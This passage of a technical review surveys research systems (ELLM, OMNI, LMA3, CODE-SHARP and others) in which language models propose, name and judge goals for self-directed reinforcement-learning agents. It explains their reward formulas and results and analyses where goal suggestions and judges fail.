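where I and s are numbers estimated from the chains. If s lies between 0 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text toward the same point, I / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. The pull is stronger when s is smaller. Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. The attractor is then 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 reaches 0.24 after one chain and about 0.45 after a second.

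Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero, while texts grew longer with some models and shorter with others. Attraction was weakest when the instruction was to rephrase and strongest when it was to continue. The results after one step also poorly predicted those after fifty. In one comparison, the Mistral model's texts were less toxic than a small Llama model's after one step, but the Llama model's were much less toxic after nine.

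These were small or early models, and the measures cover a text's style more than its ideas, so the numbers don't apply directly to goals. The finding about instructions is more relevant. "Invent something new to try" is about as open-ended as an instruction gets, so an agent that builds each goal on its last would be likely to drift. The drift need not be bad, since less toxic text is usually an improvement. But it moves toward the model's own tendencies, so if a family started such an agent off with its own habits and interests, the agent's goals might reflect them less over time. The chains had no person or physical world to interrupt the drift. An autotelic agent at least acts in a world, where a goal that fails in practice can interrupt it.

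### A record of culture rather than a member of it

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, *Science*, 2025) supports one half of the 2022 argument and casts doubt on the other. It compares language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered, usually by condensing it. A price, for example, summarizes what many buyers and sellers know but leaves most of it out. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the experience of thousands of earlier applicants.

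On this view, "cultural model" is a good name for a language model, but there is also reason for caution, because such summaries are more accurate about what is common in the training text than about what is rare or new. Farrell and colleagues point out that people have long argued over how such technologies affect cultural differences. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make societies more alike, while John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to other ways of life.

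Farrell and colleagues' doubt is about who invents the goals. In their account, people perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and design new goals and values, and cultural technologies pass the results on. A later restatement, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Colas and colleagues don't make quite that mistake, because they propose putting the language model inside an agent that acts, experiments and revises. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could do these things in principle. In March 2025 they judged existing systems to be very far from it, but that judgement is likely to become outdated sooner than their point about where a model's content comes from.

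The comparison also shows how a language model differs from Vygotsky's caretaker. An adult who helps a child to count watches the child, notices mistakes and responds to them. The child internalizes a relationship with someone who cares how things turn out. A language model has learned from a record of what many people wrote to one another, and an agent that consults it gets that record without anyone's reaction to what the agent has just done. The model can supply the content that the 2022 argument needs, such as concepts, customs and common interests, but the correction has to come from people nearby.

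Farrell and colleagues suggest recovering some of the variety that a single summary loses by having several models with different perspectives debate one another. That would work only if the models really differed. Because models from different companies are similar, a designer using ordinary chatbots could not count on much disagreement and would probably have to build the differences in.

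## ELLM: a language model suggests what to explore

Colas and colleagues (2022) suggested that an agent could ask a language model for goals. Du, Watkins and colleagues, including Colas, built a system that does this, called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023). They started from the problem that an agent driven by curiosity can explore uselessly, for example by endlessly rearranging the furniture in a house to find novelty. People explore more selectively. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game assumes that keys open doors and that snakes might be enemies, and explores much less well when the game lacks such clues.

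### How a suggestion becomes a reward

ELLM repeats the following steps throughout an episode.

1. A program called a state captioner puts the agent's situation into words, such as what it can see, which object it is facing and what it is carrying.
2. The language model receives this caption, a list of allowed verbs and a question about what to do next. It outputs a few suggestions.
3. The system removes any suggestion that the agent has already achieved in the same episode.
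4. The agent acts, and a second program, the transition captioner, describes what it did.
5. A sentence encoder converts the description and each suggestion into lists of numbers, and the system compares them.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For a caption c, a suggestion g and an encoder E,

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

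The agent's reward depends on the best match among the k suggestions:

R = max Δ(c, g_i) over i = 1, …, k, if this is above a threshold T; otherwise R = 0

Suppose the agent faces a patch of grass, with water and a cow nearby, and the language model suggests "drink water", "chop grass" and "attack cow". Let T be 0.8. If the agent chops the grass, the caption is "chop grass" and its similarities to the three suggestions might be 0.3, 1 and 0.4, so the reward is 1. The system then drops "chop grass" for the rest of the episode. If the agent chops more grass, the best remaining match is 0.4, which is below T, so the reward is 0. When the system didn't drop achieved goals, agents learned to repeat a few easy ones.

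The agent earns a reward for achieving any of the suggestions, so it doesn't choose among them. Du and colleagues trained one version that receives the suggestions as input and another that doesn't. The two explored about equally well, perhaps because the agent can tell from the scene alone what is likely to be rewarded. The version without the suggestions has no goal-conditioned policy, so it isn't an autotelic agent by the usual definition.

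### Drinking water and walking into lava

Du and colleagues wanted goals to be diverse, so that some would resemble whatever people later ask for. The goals should also fit the context, so that the agent tries to chop a tree only when one is in view. Finally, they should agree with common sense about what is feasible and what people care about. Chopping a tree is a better goal than drinking one because it can be done, and drinking water is a better goal than walking into lava because people are more likely to want it.

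The lava example is about whether people would endorse a goal, which IMAGINE ignored when it made new goals by swapping words. ELLM avoids lava only to the extent that the language model rarely suggests it, which depends on what people tend to write about such situations.

### What the agents learned in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, and many achievements depend on earlier ones. Du and colleagues replaced its single all-purpose "do" action with pairs of verbs and nouns. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a skeleton. They also made the game easier, for instance by halving the wood needed for a crafting table. The language model was OpenAI's Codex.

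They compared ELLM with an oracle, which represents the best possible result, and with methods that reward novelty. Each ran five times.

| Method | What earns a reward | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Sensible goals that fit the scene, checked exactly | About 9 |
| ELLM | Actions whose captions resemble a suggestion | About 6 |
| Novelty | Any action on the right object, even drinking a tree, once per episode | Under 3 |
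| APT | Situations unlike others in the agent's memory | Under 3 |
| RND | Situations where a trained network's predictions are poor | Under 3 |

The researchers then gave new agents seven specific tasks, such as making a wooden sword, and let the earlier agents choose half of the new agents' exploratory moves. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, though the results varied a lot between runs.

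About two-thirds of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable:

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Chop tree" | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the moment | "Mine stone" with no pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | "Mine grass" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter | "Make path" | 5.0% | 0% |

Suggestions that defy common sense make up a sixth of the total but a third of the rewarded goals. The captioner describes the action the agent attempts, so an agent that tries to mine grass gets the caption "mine grass" and a reward, even if nothing happens. Impossible goals do no harm here because they never match a caption.

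The prompt also supplied some of the good suggestions. It included two sample scenes with seven suggestions between them. Of the 21 different actions that earned rewards, ten were good, and six of those ten were already in the prompt. Du and colleagues tried another prompt with only two sample suggestions and a list of instructions, one of which ruled out anything impossible or undesirable. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1 per cent, and more than half of the rewarded goals went against common sense. The agents explored about as well as before, so the number of achievements is a poor measure of whether the goals make sense.

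### Tidying a house

Housekeep, the other test, is a simulated house where a robot puts misplaced objects where they belong. The correct places come from asking many people, so the test also measures agreement with human judgment. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. They asked a version of GPT-3 whether each object should go in each place, and accepted a pairing if "yes" was more probable than "no". The robot earned rewards for picking up objects in the wrong place and for putting them in an accepted one.

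The language model rejected 88 to 94 per cent of the wrong places but accepted only 50 to 88 per cent of the right ones. Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, and the researchers suspect that people disagreed about these cases too. During practice, ELLM moved more objects to their correct places than the other methods in three of the four rooms. It did best in the two rooms where the language model's answers agreed most with people's. Du and colleagues deliberately chose a domain in which sensible goals would help, so the result shows that human-like suggestions can be useful but doesn't show how often they are.

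### What the agent cannot aim at

ELLM rewards the agent only for doing what the language model suggests. In Crafter, the language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so ELLM did not reward the agent for learning to make one. Du and colleagues propose adding a reward for novelty, telling the language model what the agent has already achieved, or training it on the particular environment.

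The language model tends to suggest plausible goals, which helps with two of the three questions about self-set goals. Most suggestions are intelligible, including impossible ones such as "build a house". They are also more likely to be endorsed than goals made by swapping words, though some plausible goals are unwelcome. "Attack cow" counts as sensible because the prompt describes a game, but a household robot with the same prompt might be told to attack a pet. To guard against the stereotypes that language models pick up, Du and colleagues suggest filtering the goals, adding guidelines to the prompt, or asking the model yes-or-no questions about a limited list of goals. The suggestions don't help with the third question, whether a success test is faithful, because they come without a test.

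The test depends on the captioners, which also restrict the goals. The state captioner lists the kinds of object in view but not their number or position. One of the seven later tasks was planting two saplings in a row, and Du and colleagues expected even a skilled ELLM agent to have no practice at it, since the captioner cannot describe a row. This restriction keeps goals within words that people understand, but it hides side effects that people would object to. If a robot hand watered the plant and knocked over the lamp, a captioner that describes only the action would output "water plant".

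An imperfect captioner most affects how faithfully the reward matches what the agent did. To test this, Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Its captions were more varied, for example "You just stared at the sea", so they lowered the threshold to 0.5 to allow for this. The reward then missed 11 per cent of achievements on average. It missed every instance of chopping grass, because people had described the result, a sapling, and not the action. Agents also often received the reward for "chop grass" after chopping a tree. Such false rewards were common when two goals shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". ELLM's performance dropped but remained fairly good.

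*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested similarity rewards in Crafter and two other games and found that they were often high even when an episode did not match its instruction. In simulations, rewarding the agent for things it had not done slowed learning considerably and did more damage than missing rewards. Removing the captioner does not remove the problem. In the approach that *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes, a network trained on pairs of images and captions compares the camera image directly with the goal sentence, but the score still measures similarity, not whether the goal was reached. The LMA3 paper also criticized earlier systems for, among other things, their hand-built captions.

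### Using a language model to judge what is interesting

ELLM's suggestions depend on the current scene, not on what the agent can already do. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose what the agent should practise next, given its skills. Zhang and colleagues argue that learning progress alone is a poor guide because an agent can make progress forever on trivial variations, such as laying out silverware in slightly different arrangements. Formulas for novelty also fail, because an agent finds ways to score well on them without doing anything new. People can recognize an interesting task without a formula, and Zhang and colleagues assume that language models have learned to do the same from human writing.

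OMNI first weights each task by learning progress. It then gives a language model the tasks the agent does well and prompts it to predict which of the others people would typically find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of any task the model labels boring by 0.001, so of two tasks with equal progress, the agent practises the interesting one a thousand times as often.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in a version of Crafter with 15 tasks that counted as interesting, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also tested it in BabyAI, a grid world, on 1,364 tasks made of up to five instructions. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

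| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Crafter tasks learned | Interesting Crafter tasks learned | BabyAI tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

For comparison, the researchers built a perfect judge of which tasks were interesting, and it did barely better than the language model. But the researchers had decided which tasks counted as interesting, so this shows that the language model could recognize repetition, not that its judgments match people's interests more generally.

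Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested whether a language model could pick out the theorems that mathematicians single out in a library of formal proofs, for instance by listing them as main results. Shown only the statements of one such theorem and one other, the model ranked the singled-out theorem higher in 76 to 81 per cent of cases. A simple formula based on features such as the length of the proof did slightly better, and combining the two did better still. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models and people select goals differently in a task where both choose what to learn.

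Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. Agents learned 13 tasks this way, compared with two when the system added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress. The code solves the problem of similar wording but can still fail to match the goal. For "Slice the potato with the knife", GPT-4's code checked that the potato was visible, then that the knife was visible, and then that the potato was sliced, but not that the agent had used the knife.

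Zhang and colleagues expect a language model's judgment of what is interesting to develop flaws once a system optimizes for it, and suggest correcting it with human feedback. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check, in which a model compares each new task with the most similar existing ones and keeps it only if it is interestingly different.

### Choosing for the learner

In 2025, researchers replaced captions with models that can interpret images and video. *SENSEI* asks such a model which of two images from earlier play is more interesting, and trains a reward function on its answers. The agent heads for interesting situations and then explores around them. The results still depend partly on which situations the earlier play reached.

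*SIMA 2* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, presents an agent that plays three-dimensional video games. One Gemini model gives it instructions that it can probably carry out, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions to match people's preferences on a small set of videos. In ASKA, a survival game new to the agent, it passed under a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first and eventually passed them all. Its average score exceeded that of experienced human players, although Gemini awarded the scores. The team then let Gemini set the tasks as well, and tested the trained agent by giving it instructions themselves. It got much further in the game than before and built a shelter within an hour. The goals stayed close to what people wanted partly because the prompt told Gemini to concentrate on skills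 that advance the game.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, doubt that such judgments suit the learner. OMNI in effect picks what a person would want to learn next, but a person and a program know different things and learn in different ways. They add that language models have no special insight into what they themselves could learn. The MAGELLAN system of Gaven and colleagues partly addresses the second point, because its agent learns to predict its own progress from experience.

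In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) ask a language model whether practice at one goal will help with another. They wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter, each with an exact success test. Before training, they asked Gemini 3.7 Flash about every pair of goals five times. For example, the link from collecting 32 pieces of wood to collecting 64 got a weight of 1 if the model answered in all five rounds that the first would help with the second, and 0.6 if it answered that in three.

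The system uses these weights to give each goal m a downstream potential D(m), which is high if m leads to important goals that the agent has not yet mastered. Each further goal counts according to its importance and the best chain of links to it, and every link in the chain multiplies its contribution by 0.3. If 64 pieces of wood is the only goal that matters, the link from 32 pieces contributes 0.3, and a chain of two full-weight links contributes 0.09. The score for practising m is then

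S(m) = h(LP(m)) · [w(m) + D(m)]

where LP(m) is the recent learning progress, h makes it positive, and w(m) is the goal's own importance. The last two terms are rescaled to make them comparable. A smaller share of the practice goes to goals that the agent cannot yet achieve but that the language model considers within reach, given what the agent can do.

When only one goal mattered, this helped a great deal. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents succeeded at placing a furnace 79 per cent of the time and at reaching the dungeon 44 per cent, compared with 0 and 2 per cent for learning progress alone. For 64 pieces of wood, the rates were 17 and 0 per cent. Agents that practised only the target goal ended with no success on any of the study's four targets. When all 256 goals mattered equally, the gain was mostly in speed, unless the agent could use skills it had learned for other goals, which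 raised its average success rate to 31.3 per cent from 25.5.

In this system, the language model decides only the order of practice, so it cannot introduce a goal that no one intended. But the agent never goes beyond the list of goals that Pappalardo and colleagues wrote. One of those goals is to stand next to lava, which a Craftax player has to do to cover the lava with stone, although it sounds unwise out of context.

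## LMA3: a language model names, proposes and judges the goals

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent), an agent with no hand-written goals or rewards. One language model, a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, proposes something new to try before each episode, names what the agent achieved afterward, and judges whether attempts succeeded. In IMAGINE, a script, a word-swapping rule and a small trained network shared these jobs. The researchers treat ChatGPT as a crude model of human interests, biases and common sense.

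### A kitchen made of text

The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It receives a description of what is in view and responds with a command such as "take knife". An episode lasts 25 commands. The game accepts 143 commands, but only 30 to 50 are available at any moment. For instance, the agent can't cut an apple before picking up the knife.

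Every episode starts from the same kitchen and a command always has the same effect, so Colas and colleagues could do without a neural policy. Instead, the agent uses a dictionary that pairs each goal description with a sequence of commands that once achieved it. To pursue a goal, the agent replays the sequence. If it later reaches the same goal in fewer commands, the shorter sequence replaces the longer one.

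LMA3 stores each skill as a recording of actions because training a neural policy would have cost too much. The experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, at about $4,400, and a single run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240. Colas and colleagues estimated that a neural policy would need a hundred times as many episodes, or about $22,400 per run. A recording might fail if the potatoes were moved, but the researchers say they wanted to study the goals rather than build robust skills.

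### One goal through the loop

One goal ChatGPT proposed was to serve a meal of roasted potato slices and fried, diced apple. The following account of that goal's history includes some invented details.

1. In the first episode the agent has no goals, so it issues random commands. Suppose it happens to pick up a knife and a yellow potato, and slices the potato at step 9.
2. ChatGPT receives the transcript and lists up to ten of the most interesting or creative things the agent achieved, each with the step at which it happened. What the agent was trying to do doesn't matter. One item is "slice a yellow potato (step 9)".
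3. In a separate call, ChatGPT receives the transcript again and answers yes or no to each item on the list.
4. The answer is yes, so the first nine commands go into the dictionary under "slice a yellow potato".
5. For 4,000 episodes the agent picks goals at random from its dictionary and plays them back. It spends the remaining steps on random commands, favouring those it has seldom used. In this way it also learns to dice and fry the apple and to cook the potato in the oven.
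6. From then on, ChatGPT starts each episode by proposing a goal. It receives the previous transcript and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, and it must build something new out of two to four of them. It proposes the meal, with the three cooking skills as steps.
7. The agent plays the three recordings one after another. One time in five it breaks off the last recording at a random point and experiments from there.
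8. ChatGPT judges the meal, each of the three steps and a new list of descriptions. If the meal passes, it can serve as a step in a later, longer goal.

Each recording starts from the kitchen's initial state, so the second and third in a chain may not fit the kitchen after the first has changed it.

Asking for a short list of interesting achievements also keeps the relabeling selective. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), an earlier study of agents in a text world by four of the same researchers, found that selective relabeling matters. The judge receives the whole transcript, so it can check goals that depend on the order of events, such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. ELLM's captions described one action at a time, so they could not support such a goal.

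### What the 69 test goals measure

There is no agreed list of things that an agent that sets its own goals should learn. Colas and colleagues set what they call a minimal requirement: the agent should learn at least some of the things people would want done in this kitchen. They wrote 69 goals by combining types of action with suitable objects, as in "slice the red apple" or "open the fridge", and added the task of following the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook. LMA3 had no access to the list. For comparison, they trained another agent on these 69 goals, with hand-written code to detect when each was achieved.

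| Agent | Success on the 69 goals, after a search of its memory |
|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 0.98 |
| Without the elaborate examples in the prompt | 0.99 |
| Without those examples or the goal generator | 0.98 |
| Without those examples or step-by-step reasoning | 0.96 |
| Trained on the 69 goals | 1.00 |

These averages over five runs were measured after the hand-written detector had searched every sequence in the agent's memory for those that achieved a test goal, whatever the agent had called them. Before that step the success rate was lower. Colas and colleagues plot it without printing a number, and describe it as "a large fraction" of the goals for most versions of the system. The difference comes from things the agent had done but ChatGPT had not named. For example, an agent might slice a red apple while making a meal, and all ten descriptions might be about the meal.

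The score of 0.98 therefore means the agents had done nearly everything on the list at some point. A person who told an agent to slice the red apple would get the lower rate, because the agent might have no entry under that name.

The version without a goal generator did as well as the full system, so inventing goals made no difference to this score. The researchers did not include an agent that only issued random commands. Over 10,000 episodes of 25 commands each, such an agent might have achieved much of the list, since most of the goals take only a few commands. The cookbook recipe was harder. The agent had to take cilantro and parsley from the fridge, find the knife in the cupboard, slice the parsley, and prepare and eat the meal. After the memory search, two of the five full LMA3 runs had managed it, as had three of the five runs without the elaborate examples.

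### Nine thousand descriptions

The full system collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, or about 60 for every command in the game. Many of them must therefore describe the same events in different words. For example, "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" count as two descriptions.

To get a better idea of the variety, Colas and colleagues borrowed a measure from ecology. They treated the first word of each goal, reduced to its stem, as a species, and the goals that begin with it as individuals. If p_s is the share of goals with stem s, the diversity is

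D^q = (Σ_s p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

For q = 0, this is the number of stems. As q approaches 1, it becomes the number of equally common stems that would give the same variety. If an agent has eight goals, of which four begin with "cut", two with "open", one with "fry" and one with "hide", then D⁰ is 4 and D¹ is about 3.4, because "cut" takes up half the list. The measure still counts "grab" and "pick" as different stems, so it only partly solves the problem of synonyms.

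LMA3 was more varied than any of its reduced versions, and the agent trained on the 69 goals was the least varied. Switching on the goal generator after 4,000 episodes added only a little variety. Removing the step-by-step reasoning from the prompts greatly reduced variety. LMA3 also found more goals that no other run found.

### Steering by example

The largest lasting gain in variety came from changing the prompt that asks ChatGPT to name achievements. This prompt contains two sample transcripts with sample answers. In the plain version, the answers are goals such as "roast a white onion" and "open the trash can". In the elaborate version, the answers to the same transcripts include "use the oven for the second time", "open three containers" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". Agents with the elaborate version collected more goals that combined or counted actions,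 and slightly more goals with category words such as "fruit" or "container".

Colas and colleagues count 11 examples in each version, although the elaborate prompt they print has ten. The examples may not be the only cause of the difference, because the sample reasoning before them also changed. The researchers also measured abstraction partly by counting words such as "and", "two" and "three", which occur in the elaborate examples, so some of the increase may be imitation of the examples' form. ELLM's prompt had a similar influence, since it already contained most of the sensible actions that ELLM rewarded.

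Even so, this kind of steering takes very little effort. A person wrote about ten short lines once, and they shaped the goals of a whole run. In Help Me Explore, by contrast, the partner had to specify every relation among five blocks each time it proposed a goal. Someone who wanted an agent to set goals about storing food properly could presumably write ten examples of them.

Because steering an agent with examples takes so little effort, carelessly chosen examples may have as much influence as careful ones. Colas and colleagues also steered only the complexity of the goals, and did not test whether examples can keep an agent away from goals that people would object to.

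### Tidying, wasting and hiding

Nearly all the goals that LMA3 collected are easy to understand. They vary much more in whether people would want the agent to pursue them and whether ChatGPT could tell if the agent had succeeded. Colas and colleagues did not ask people about individual goals, so the answers below are informal judgments.

| Goal | Intelligible? | Endorsed? | Faithful test? |
|---|---|---|---|
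| "Slice a yellow potato" | Yes | Yes, if someone wants to eat it | Yes, the game reports the slicing |
| "Tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" | Yes | Yes | For the knife, but not for the kitchen |
| "Pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher" | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| "Waste food" | Yes | No | Only if people agree on what counts as waste |
| "Hide an object" | Yes | It depends on whose object it is | No, because nobody is there to hide it from |

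The tidying goal includes its own test, which is much narrower than its aim. An agent that puts the knife in the drawer but leaves fried potatoes on every chair still passes. This matters more once such a goal becomes a step in a larger plan, because the generator receives only the goal's description and may treat the kitchen as tidy.

"Waste food" shows how a criticism can become a goal. The agent had presumably spoiled something or thrown it away, and ChatGPT described this with a word that expresses disapproval, as a person might. Hindsight relabeling then stored the description as a goal like any other. During the first 4,000 episodes LMA3 picks goals at random from its dictionary, so it was as likely to pick wasting food as slicing a potato. ChatGPT could probably have pointed out that people disapprove of waste, but Colas and colleagues asked it only for goals that were interesting,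 impressive, novel or creative.

The goal "hide an object" is hard to judge from a transcript. If the agent puts the knife in the cupboard, the text is the same whether one calls this storing, tidying or hiding. The difference depends on what other people know and expect, and CookingWorld has no other people. In a shared house, a judge with only a record of the agent's movements would accept all three descriptions, although the difference would matter to someone looking for the knife.

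### Why nearly all the proposals were recipes

The goals that ChatGPT proposed before an episode were much less varied than those it named afterwards. Nearly all were meals, which differed in their ingredients or in qualities such as being vegetarian or colourful. Colas and colleagues attribute this to CookingWorld, which offers little besides ingredients and kitchen appliances.

That must be part of the explanation, since the proposals had to be made up of things the agent had already done in that kitchen. But the same kitchen also led to "hide an object" and "choose to place an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter". The two examples in the generator's prompt, doing the dishes and lighting a fire, were not recipes either. A model asked for a creative idea in a kitchen probably gives the most common one, much as most models compared time to a river when Jiang and colleagues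 asked for a metaphor for time.

When ChatGPT describes an episode, it has to describe whatever happened, including the results of random commands. When it proposes a goal, it relies more on what people usually do. If this is right, much of the variety in LMA3's goals came from the agent's random actions, and a larger world would add less variety to the proposed goals than Colas and colleagues hope. They suggest trying Minecraft, which would be a fair test.

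*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) presents acting first as a remedy for the shortcomings of proposing tasks first. One language model explores an environment and then writes instructions that fit what it did. A second model trains on these pairs of instructions and actions, and the first produces new pairs aimed at the second's weaknesses. This extends LMA3's relabeling to agents that are themselves language models.

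### When the judge is wrong

LMA3's only reward is ChatGPT's verdict. To check the verdicts, Colas and colleagues compared them with human labels for 100 trajectories, 56 successes and 44 failures. ChatGPT judged 91 per cent of each group correctly, so it missed about five real successes and accepted about four failures. Because the sample included only 44 failures, the true rate of false positives could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent.

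An error rate of 9 per cent does little harm when about half of all attempts succeed. But if most attempts fail, there are many more failures for the judge to accept by mistake. If p is the real success rate, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

0.91p / (0.91p + 0.09(1 − p))

For 1,000 attempts, this works out as follows.

| Real success rate | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are real |
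|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 510 | 40 | 93% |
| 20% | 182 | 72 | 72% |
| 10% | 91 | 81 | 53% |
| 5% | 46 | 86 | 35% |
| 1% | 9 | 89 | 9% |

Many of LMA3's checks belong near the top of the table, because the judge checks descriptions written by a model that has just processed the transcript, and most of these are presumably true. Even if the model made up one description in five, only about 2 per cent of those that passed the check would be false. But this estimate assumes that the two calls make independent mistakes, and both go to the same version of ChatGPT, which may well misread a transcript the same way twice.

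A goal that the agent keeps failing to reach belongs nearer the bottom. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it has accepted at least one failure is 61 per cent after ten attempts and 91 per cent after 25. One such error is enough to put a faulty recording in the dictionary. A correct recording replaces it only if it is shorter, and faulty ones tend to be short because they leave out some of the work.

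Mistakes about timing have a similar effect. A recording ends at the step where ChatGPT judges that the goal was reached, so if that step is too early, the recording stops before the goal is reached. The researchers' own sample answers contain such mistakes. One places the cutting of a potato at step 84, but the player in the transcript picks up the potato at that step and slices it at step 85.

Colas and colleagues also used the judge to measure how well the agents had mastered the goals they discovered. With these error rates, an agent whose real success rate is p gets a measured rate of 0.09 + 0.82p, so an agent that never succeeded would get a measured rate of 9 per cent.

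LMA3 can tolerate its judge's false rewards because it replays recordings in a kitchen that never changes. A neural policy learning by trial and error fails at almost everything at first, so most of the rewards it received from such a judge would be undeserved. Colas and colleagues nonetheless recommend moving to that setting. This could impair learning, because false rewards did more damage than missing ones in the tests of similarity rewards in Crafter.

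### Goals written as code

Researchers have since tried asking the language model to write a program that tests for success, instead of judging each attempt itself. Such a program checks the state of the game directly, gives the same answer every time and takes almost no computation to run. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) have a model write each goal as a reward function, guided by estimates of how difficult and how learnable it is. A single agent practises these goals and chooses among them by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of the goals was learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward functions are built around named sequences of subgoals, which makes them similar to LMA3's chains.

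Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) extended the idea in *CODE-SHARP* by giving a Qwen3 model a game's source code and having it write each goal as a short Python program. The program contains a test for success and an ordered list of conditions to meet before attempting the goal, each linked to an existing goal that brings it about. For "craft a stone pickaxe", the program checks whether the agent has wood, has stone and is next to a crafting table, in that order.

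At every step of the game, the system works out which goal the agent should pursue right now. For a goal σ and a state s,

T(σ, s) = T(u_i, s) if c_i is the first unmet condition of σ; otherwise T(σ, s) = σ

where u_i is the goal linked to condition c_i. Suppose the agent has wood but no stone. The system switches to "mine stone", finds that this requires a wooden pickaxe, and switches again to "craft a wooden pickaxe" if the agent has none. The agent earns a reward for each of these goals as it completes them, so a new goal requires it to learn only one new piece of behaviour.

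New goals must pass several checks. Each round, a language model picks up to two candidates based on whether they are correct, feasible and different from existing goals. Each candidate's program must run without errors. Then a copy of the agent trains with the new goal included, and the goal stays only if the copy's success rate on it rises by more than five percentage points. This last check would remove "grow red lamp" but keep "waste food", which is easy to learn.

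In Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter, Bornemann and colleagues removed all mention of the game's 22 official achievements from the model's input, then tested the agents on those achievements.

| Method | Median success | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| OMNI | 15.8% | 39.2% |
| ELLM | 8.1% | 39.8% |

The averages are closer than the medians because CODE-SHARP's agents did badly on some goals the game's designers had listed. They never placed a stone or woke up, and defeated a zombie in only 14 per cent of episodes. ELLM's agents woke up in 85 per cent of episodes and defeated zombies in 97 per cent. To test an agent on an achievement, the researchers gave it whichever of its own goals had the most similar name, so an achievement with no close counterpart among those goals would naturally score near zero.

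Bornemann and colleagues also tried a simulated three-dimensional kitchen, using a smaller Qwen model that received only a description of the opening scene. They wrote 98 achievements, from putting away utensils to frying sliced potatoes. Median success was 66.7 per cent for CODE-SHARP and zero for both ELLM and OMNI. The researchers deliberately included only combinations of objects and places that are typical of kitchens, such as perishable food in the fridge, so the test measures how much ordinary kitchen work the agents learned, but not how many strange goals they also practised.

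Long runs in a larger version of Craftax produced about 90 goals each, and one pair of goals surprised the researchers. For a dark mine, the model wrote a goal of walking to the edge of the lit area, and later a goal of placing a torch there. An agent that alternates between the two lights up the mine as it explores. Any player would understand these goals and their use, although nobody had asked for them. These runs could not show whether other new goals were dangerous, because the researchers kept the agent's health above a minimum.

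Code can also contain errors, and a mistake in a program affects every attempt at that goal, whereas an ordinary mistake by the judge in LMA3 affects one attempt. One of CODE-SHARP's programs sent the agent down into the dungeon to fight an orc warrior before it had made a stone sword. To correct such errors, CODE-SHARP has the model rewrite programs with low success rates, and keeps a new version if the agent does better with it. Across the revised goals, the average success rate rose from 24.3 to 41.0 per cent. As Bornemann and colleagues describe them, the revisions change only the conditions and the goals linked to them, so they can't raise a program's success rate by weakening its success test, or correct a test that was wrong from the start.

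The designers also include categories drawn at random from a fixed list in each request for new goals, rather than relying on the model for variety. This is meant to prevent the kind of repetition seen in LMA3's recipes.

### Choosing among goals that nobody has seen before

LMA3 doesn't track how well it is doing. Colas and colleagues wrote that a successor should monitor its success rate or learning progress and use that to guide its goals. MAGELLAN, the system that kept its agent away from impossible goals in Little-Zoo, does this for goals written as text.

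MAGELLAN's estimator learns from the 5,000 most recent attempts, and the system keeps its last 100 versions. If C(g) is the estimated probability that the agent will achieve goal g, the learning progress on g is the gap between the newest version and the oldest,

LP(g) = |C_new(g) − C_old(g)|

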